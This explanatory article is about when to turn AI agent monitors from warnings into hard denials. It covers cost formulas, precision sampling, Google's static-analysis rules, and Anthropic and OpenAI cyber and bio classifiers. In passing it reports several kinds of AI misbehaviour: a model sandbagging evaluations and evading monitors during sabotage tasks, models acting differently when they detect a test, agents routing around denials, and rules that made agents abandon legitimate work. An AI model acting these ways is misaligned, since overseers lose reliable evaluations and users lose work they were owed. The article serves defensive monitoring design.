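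The same concern applies to auto mode. Willison pointed out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study, and a user who has stopped watching won't catch them. But the testers, who were supposed to be watching, approved 110 of those 116 commands, and people whose own checks are that weak lose little by relying on the monitor.

Drivers may also pay less attention once they know the car can brake for itself. The crash figures count all rear-end crashes, so they already include any caused by this inattention, and the cars with automatic brakes still had far fewer.

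### Warnings that people do heed

People respond better when a warning shows what will happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* links 31 of its 290 reports of mishandled files to prompts that showed a command but not its effect. A user who approves `python3 setup.py` approves whatever that script contains, which the prompt doesn't show. Developers who inspected the exact lines an agent had changed were less likely to approve destructive commands or changes to live systems, according to the survey of 203. These developers may be more careful in general, or seeing the changes may give them something concrete to judge.

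An easy alternative also helps people change course. In Cynthia and colleagues' data, the best predictor of whether developers accepted a comment was whether it included replacement code they could apply directly. Developers accepted long and complicated comments less often. Sun and colleagues likewise found that developers acted more often on short comments that contained code, and on reviews they had requested. Firefox's phishing warning was also easy to act on. Of the 20 people who saw it, 13 read all of it, but 19 understood their options.

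Warnings also work better when they are rare and look different from routine messages. CRN's *Google Chrome Users May Suffer From Attack Warning Fatigue* reports that Akhawe and Felt advise designers to limit how many warnings people see, and Egelman and colleagues recommend giving the most serious ones their own design. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 76.6% of respondents said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. Limiting a monitor's prompts to such cases would show them to people when they are most willing to read them.

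The safe outcome should not depend on anyone reading the message. Two people in the phishing study closed Internet Explorer's warning without reading it, then went back to the email and clicked the link again. They did this four or five times before concluding that the website was broken. They never understood the danger, but the warning protected them because it blocked the page unless they chose to continue.

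For the branch deletion, a prompt based on these findings would name the branches, state that they are on the shared server and that the user never mentioned it, and offer a button to delete only the local copies. If the user closed the prompt or never answered, the branches would stay. This prompt would probably do much better than the 13.6% in Anthropic's study, but nobody has measured how often people heed such a specific warning about an agent's command.

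## How reliable a warning must be before it becomes a denial

A monitor whose flags are usually wrong can still be worth enforcing. The acceptable share of wrong flags depends on the damage a flagged action would do, the harm a mistaken denial would cause, and how much of the action's damage a warning alone would prevent.

### A rule for comparing the costs

Suppose a monitor flags commands that delete branches on a shared server. Let p be its precision, H the loss from a harmful deletion, C the loss from denying a harmless one, and w the fraction of warnings that are heeded. Assume for now that warnings have no downside and that a denial always prevents the harm.

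If the system only warns, a harmful command still runs with probability 1 − w, so the average flag costs p × (1 − w) × H. If the system denies, only the wrong flags cost anything, and the average flag costs (1 − p) × C. Denial is cheaper when

p × (1 − w) × H > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + (1 − w) × H)

For example, if a wrong denial wastes one minute and a harmful deletion takes 100 minutes to repair, then C = 1 and H = 100.

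| Heed rate of the warning | Precision above which denial is cheaper | Wrong denials worth accepting for each correct one |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 100 |
| 13.6% | 1.1% | 86 |
| 72% | 3.4% | 28 |
| 95% | 17% | 5 |

Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands at ordinary approval prompts, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 heeded 72% of warnings when its prompt included company rules. The precision a warning needs before it should become a denial stays low until warnings work almost every time, so a company needs an exact heed rate only if it believes its warnings are that effective.

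C depends on how the software responds to a flag. Anthropic says a false positive in auto mode leads to a single retry. If the software ended the run instead, a wrong flag could waste eight hours overnight, or 480 minutes. With H still at 100 and a heed rate of 13.6%, the required precision would rise from 1.1% to 85%. A flag that is easily precise enough for a recoverable denial may therefore be far too imprecise to justify ending the run.

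### What the simple rule leaves out

Warnings do cost something. They take up attention, and they sometimes make the recipient give up harmless work. If v is the share of harmless flagged actions that the recipient abandons because of the warning, the required precision becomes

(1 − v) × C / ((1 − v) × C + (1 − w) × H)

If an agent obeys correct and wrong warnings equally often, v equals w, the two cancel out, and the required precision falls back to C / (C + H), or 1% in the example. A high heed rate is therefore a reason to prefer warnings only if the recipient can tell correct warnings from wrong ones. In Xiao's tests, GPT-5.4 held back 95% of the time after a genuine warning, but fake notices also stopped 27.5% of its legitimate tasks. Combining these figures, which come from different tasks, would lower the required precision from 17% to about 13%.

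Denials also fail sometimes, because an agent may find another command that does the same thing. If a denial prevents a share d of the harm, (d − w) replaces (1 − w) in the original rule. With d at 80% and the heed rate w at 72%, the required precision rises from 3.4% to 11%. If an agent gets around denials as often as it ignores warnings, no precision is high enough to justify the denial.

Because H is an average, a team that has not seen the rare, severe accidents can set it too low. Suppose 99 of every 100 harmful deletions take ten minutes to repair, and the other destroys work that takes 10,000 minutes to redo. The average is about 110 minutes. A team that had seen only the small accidents would set H at 10, and at a heed rate of 13.6% it would require a precision of 10% when 1% was enough.

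### Rare harm and auto mode's precision

Harmful actions are rare in most agents' work, which keeps precision low. The table assumes that 10 of every 10,000 actions are harmful and applies the error rates Anthropic published for auto mode in March, both for the fast filter alone and for the filter followed by the reasoning stage.

| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions flagged, of 10 | 9.3 | 8.3 |
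| Harmless actions flagged, of 9,990 | 849 | 40 |
| Precision | 1.1% | 17% |

With C = 1 and H = 100, the required precision at a heed rate of 13.6% is 1.14%. The filter alone falls just short, at 1.09%. The two stages together far exceed that requirement, and they narrowly meet the higher requirement at a heed rate of 95%.

Precision depends heavily on the assumed share of harmful actions. If 100 of the 10,000 actions were harmful, the two stages together would have a precision of 68%, and if only one were, it would be 2%. Anthropic has not published the real share. Using the same classifier to block actions could be justified at a company whose agents work on live databases but not at one whose agents edit documentation.

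An average can also hide a large group of flags that are almost always wrong. On these figures, the reasoning stage clears 809 harmless actions that the filter had flagged, along with about one harmful action, so only about 0.13% of the cleared flags were right. Denying those actions too would waste 809 minutes to save about 104, and would be worthwhile only if a harmful action wasted more than about 780 minutes. A team whose monitor gives each action a score should therefore compare the losses from denying and allowing actions separately for high, medium and low scores.

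The two stages would need a false positive rate of about 0.08%, a fifth of the published rate, for half of all flags to be correct at the same recall. Catching all ten harmful actions would raise precision only from 17% to 20%.

### How many reviewed flags are enough

A team usually estimates precision by running the rule in log-only mode and having someone judge the flagged actions. If a share x of all flags is wrong, the chance that n independent flags are all correct is (1 − x)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when x is about 3/n. So if a reviewer checks 300 flags and finds no mistakes, the team can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of its flags are wrong. If the reviewer checks only 30 and finds no mistakes, the team can only say that fewer than about 10% are wrong. If the reviewer finds one mistake, the team needs about 475 reviewed flags instead of 300 to support the 1% limit.

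If a reviewer reads 300 flags and finds no harmful action among them, the rule's precision is probably under 1%. In the example above, where the heed rate is 13.6%, that is too low to justify a denial, and the team should rewrite the rule.

Many rules can be promoted from warning to denial even when a large share of their flags are wrong. Suppose the required precision is 17% and a reviewer finds that 10 of 30 flags were correct. The 95% confidence interval for the precision runs from about 17% to 53%, so its lower end just meets the requirement.

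These calculations assume that the flags are independent. If a nightly release job is flagged 300 times for deleting the same merged branch, those flags count as one case. A useful sample covers different users, projects and weeks. Collecting it can take a while, because at the assumed rarity auto mode's two stages would produce 300 flags only after about 62,000 actions.

Reviewing flags can't reveal how many harmful actions the monitor missed. Measuring that requires known harmful cases, which are scarce. With 52 real cases, for example, auto mode's miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%. Narrowing that range to about plus or minus five percentage points would take some 220 harmful cases. If 10 in 10,000 actions are harmful, finding that many means searching 220,000 actions, so most teams will have to plant harmful actions instead.

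However, the precision of the two stages depends little on the miss rate. It stays between about 15% and 18% for miss rates from 9% to 30%. A poorly measured miss rate is therefore a weak reason to delay a denial, though it is a reason to keep other protections in place.

### What happens to the evidence after promotion

The record used to justify turning a warning into a denial comes from agents that no monitor had interrupted. Once the rule blocks actions, agents change their behavior in response, sometimes abandoning work that the rule doesn't forbid.

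Dai and Wang (2027) measured this kind of loss in *AGENTGUARD*. They derived 15 rules from 461 recorded failures of coding agents. One rule forbids weakening a failing test unless changing the test is part of the task. They then tested Claude Code, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, on 100 new tasks, each with one planted problem such as an unsafe request or a missing file. The agent attempted every task three times with the rules and three times without.

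| Outcome | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with abnormal behaviour | 207 of 300 | 80 of 300 |
| Runs that completed all legitimate work | 147 of 300 | 126 of 300 |
| Runs that did everything correctly | 65 of 300 | 105 of 300 |

Three reviewers also judged how the rules affected each run. They found that the rules prevented abnormal behaviour in 129 runs and introduced it in 7, a net reduction of 122 runs. The rules made the agent leave legitimate work undone in 55 runs, including 29 in which they also prevented abnormal behaviour. On these counts, the rules were worth having if an abnormal action did more than about 0.45 times as much harm as a piece of legitimate work left undone (55 ÷ 122).

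The ratio would probably be different in ordinary use, where most tasks contain no planted problem. The reviewers could also see which runs had the rules, which may have affected their judgements. Still, a log-only trial would have recorded none of the 55 losses, because the agent would never have learned that a monitor had flagged it. AGENTGUARD doesn't intercept actions, so its instructions alone caused these losses, which is further evidence that warnings can do harm even when they block nothing.

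Turning a warning into a denial also removes the best evidence about whether the flag was right, because reviewers can judge whether a blocked command looked dangerous but can't see what it would have done. Flag counts become harder to interpret too, because an agent that tries a forbidden command three times produces three denials where the old log would have had one entry.

One remedy is to let a small random share of flagged actions run. Given the figures for auto mode's two stages, releasing 5% of flagged actions would let through about 0.4 harmful actions per 10,000. With H at 100 minutes, that would lose about 40 minutes, roughly as much as all 40 wrong denials combined. A company might accept this for branches with a backup, but it should not release a random share of attempts to send out passwords.

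A safer method is to run the monitor on records of past accidents. OpenAI did this for an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and concluded that the safeguards on its own public products at the time would have prevented it. This kind of test can show that a monitor would have stopped a particular step, but not what the agent would have tried next.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested in an artificial environment and behave differently. The second version of Petri, Anthropic's tool for automated tests of model behaviour, has more realistic scenarios for this reason. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being detected when researchers pushed it to evade the monitors. It could also sometimes evade the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. If an agent behaves well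 only because it suspects a test, the team will underestimate how common harm is in real work, and therefore how precise its monitor would be there. The team may also overestimate recall, because the harmful actions the agent takes in a test may be easier to detect than those it would take in real work.

### Google's standard for breaking a build

Google has made this kind of decision for years about checks on its programmers' code. A compiler, which turns source code into runnable software, can treat a suspicious pattern as an error and stop, while a comment during code review is only advisory.

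*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* sets out four conditions for making a check a compiler error:

- Programmers can easily understand the problem.
- They can easily fix it, preferably with a correction that the tool supplies.
- The check never stops correct code.
- It concerns whether the code works, not its style.

Error Prone is Google's tool for checking Java code. Its *Criteria for new checks* also state that the problem a check detects should occur at a small but noticeable rate. A pattern that turns up constantly is probably harmless.

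For comments in code review, Google accepts up to 10% "effective false positives", reports that led the programmer to do nothing useful. This includes correct reports that the programmer didn't understand, but not mistaken ones that prompted the programmer to make the code clearer. Google adopted this measure after correct warnings had led to few fixes. During a company-wide week of bug fixing in 2009, engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings from an earlier tool and filed bug reports for 44% of them, but fixed only 16%.

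According to Google, its engineers fix every existing instance of a problem before they turn the new check for it into an error. They run the check over the entire codebase, generate corrections automatically, test them and commit them. They fixed 31 instances this way while introducing one check for a faulty calculation. Kubernetes instead leaves existing programs running under the old rules. Google's method takes more work at first, but nobody is surprised by a denial months later. A company could use Google's method for a coding agent by rewriting its release scripts before it blocked the deletions they perform.

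Google also demotes checks based on feedback in code review. Each comment from a check has a "Not useful" button, which reports the problem to the check's owner, and reviewers can click "Please fix" to ask for a change. If the ratio of "Not useful" to "Please fix" clicks exceeds 10%, Google disables the check until its owner improves it. The ratio doesn't count programmers who ignore a comment without clicking, so the true share of unhelpful comments could be higher.

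Sometimes only the wording of the message needed to change. Programmers complained about one check roughly once a week because they thought it had miscounted the items in a line of code. The check was right every time, and the complaints stopped after the team rewrote the message to explain the actual mistake.

Applying Google's thresholds to AI agents would be a mistake. Under the cost rule, requiring 99% precision makes sense only if a wrong denial does 99 times as much harm as a real problem would still do after a warning. That may be true of a compiler error, because a broken build can hold up many people, while tests and reviewers catch many bugs later anyway. It isn't true when a wrong denial makes an agent retry once and a missed deletion destroys someone's work. Google's 10% limit on mistaken comments also makes sense only if comments have a downside.

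### From monitoring misuse to blocking it

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promoted a different kind of signal, classifiers that detect when someone is using a model to prepare a cyberattack. A warning is of little use here because it would go to the attacker, who would presumably almost always ignore it. The practical choice is to record the request or refuse it.

Anthropic moved towards refusal in stages. In February, it introduced probes with Claude Opus 4.6, which monitor the model's internal activity and flag possible misuse as it happens. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was also expanding its ability to block malicious traffic. Anthropic expected mistakes and warned that blocking "will create friction for legitimate research and some defensive work" (Axios, *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws*, 2026).

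Claude Opus 4.7 came with automatic blocking. Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards* reports that Anthropic was testing the safeguards on a less capable model before releasing its stronger Mythos-class models more widely. This resembles testing a new rule on a few machines, except that the safeguards actually blocked requests. Harmful requests that got through did less damage because the model was weaker, and Anthropic could learn how customers reacted to mistakes.

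Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a much stricter setting for Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests it knew were probably harmless, and called this a safety margin. In a later post, Anthropic sorted requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, covert control of hacked machines | Block |
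| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing code that exploits a flaw | Block until Anthropic can better restrict access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, repairing known flaws | Allow, with some false positives |

Three days after the launch, the US government restricted exports of the model after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Anthropic suspended access for everyone, then trained a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless coding and debugging more often. Anthropic's own tests had found that weaker models could identify the same flaws, so by its account a miss added little danger. But this miss led to all customers losing access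 for nearly three weeks. A company's H can include such consequences, which have little to do with how harmful the request was.

The biology safeguards were even stricter at first. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked because Anthropic feared that someone could use the model to develop a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier, introduced in August, cut blocked biology requests by about 85% in the company's tests. If all the newly allowed requests were harmless, at most about 15% of the original flags had been correct. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches dangerous requests, but does not give a miss rate for either version.

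OpenAI began blocking as a precaution. It had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February, had reached OpenAI's "High" level of cyber capability, but it applied the safeguards for that level because it couldn't rule this out. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, classifiers sent suspicious traffic to GPT-5.2, a less capable model. Restrictions initially applied to whole accounts, but OpenAI planned to judge most requests individually so that a false flag would disrupt less of a customer's work.

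OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a way for security professionals to verify their identity and keep using the stronger model. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI reduced classifier refusals for vetted defenders. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes a similar scheme, which now has three levels of access and lets Anthropic narrow or withdraw access it has granted.

Both companies reduced C by sending many blocked requests to a weaker model, which may still give a useful answer. They also varied the response by user. A request to exploit a software flaw is less likely to be malicious if it comes from a verified security company, so the same flag has lower precision for that customer. OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

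OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that when suspicious traffic from a customer's software exceeds certain thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access to its most cyber-capable models. If the customer hasn't given each of its users a separate identifier, the whole organisation can lose access. Customers can appeal to regain access before a seven-day period ends. Revoking access is harsher than rerouting a single request, so it needs much better evidence.

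None of these announcements gives the precision of the flags, so outsiders can't check whether the promotions were justified. The companies rely mainly on the size of H. If a missed request could do a million times as much damage as a wrong refusal, the cost rule favours blocking even when only one flag in a million is correct. That may be sound for biological weapons, but if H were exaggerated, the same reasoning would justify blocking almost anything. A company that relies on this reasoning should publish how it estimated H and keep measuring how much harmless work it blocks.

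Monitors that inspect a model's internal activity, such as Anthropic's probes, may become more important. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic sees growing urgency to improve, evaluate and deploy them because more of a model's thinking may happen without appearing in its written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so a monitor that reads only the written reasoning may miss more.

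A monitor that is too unreliable to be the main defence can still be good enough to block the actions it flags. If it misses half of all harmful actions but most of its flags are correct, enforcing those flags is worthwhile, as long as the other safeguards stay in place.

### A checklist for promotion and demotion

A team deciding whether to promote a rule for an AI agent could take the following steps:

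1. Choose the exact response and estimate C for it. A denial that costs one retry and a termination that loses a night's work need separate decisions.
2. Estimate H from the worst plausible accidents as well as those in the log. Then calculate the required precision for both a low and a high heed rate.
3. Draw a random sample of flags from different users, projects and weeks, and have someone other than the rule's author judge them. Promote the rule only if the lower end of the confidence interval exceeds the required precision.
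4. Plant harmful actions and replay past accidents to estimate how much the monitor misses. Keep other protections in place for those cases.
5. Run ordinary tasks with the denial on and off, and count the legitimate work that agents abandon.
6. Before enforcement begins, change any routine that the rule would break or write an exception for it. Write a denial message that gives the reason and a permitted alternative.
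7. Enforce the rule for one team first, with a way to appeal. Decide in advance whether actions should run when the monitor crashes.
8. Keep reviewing a sample of denials and every appeal. Let a random share of flagged actions run only if someone can undo them.
9. Measure again whenever the agent's model, the monitor or the team's way of working changes.
10. Set the conditions for demotion before promoting the rule, and name someone who can demote it within hours. If the required precision is 17% and reviewers find only two correct denials among 50, the confidence interval ends at about 14%, and the rule should no longer block. Where someone can undo the action, demote the rule to a warning. Where nobody can, replace the denial with an approval prompt, so that the action still waits for a person while the team repairs the rule.
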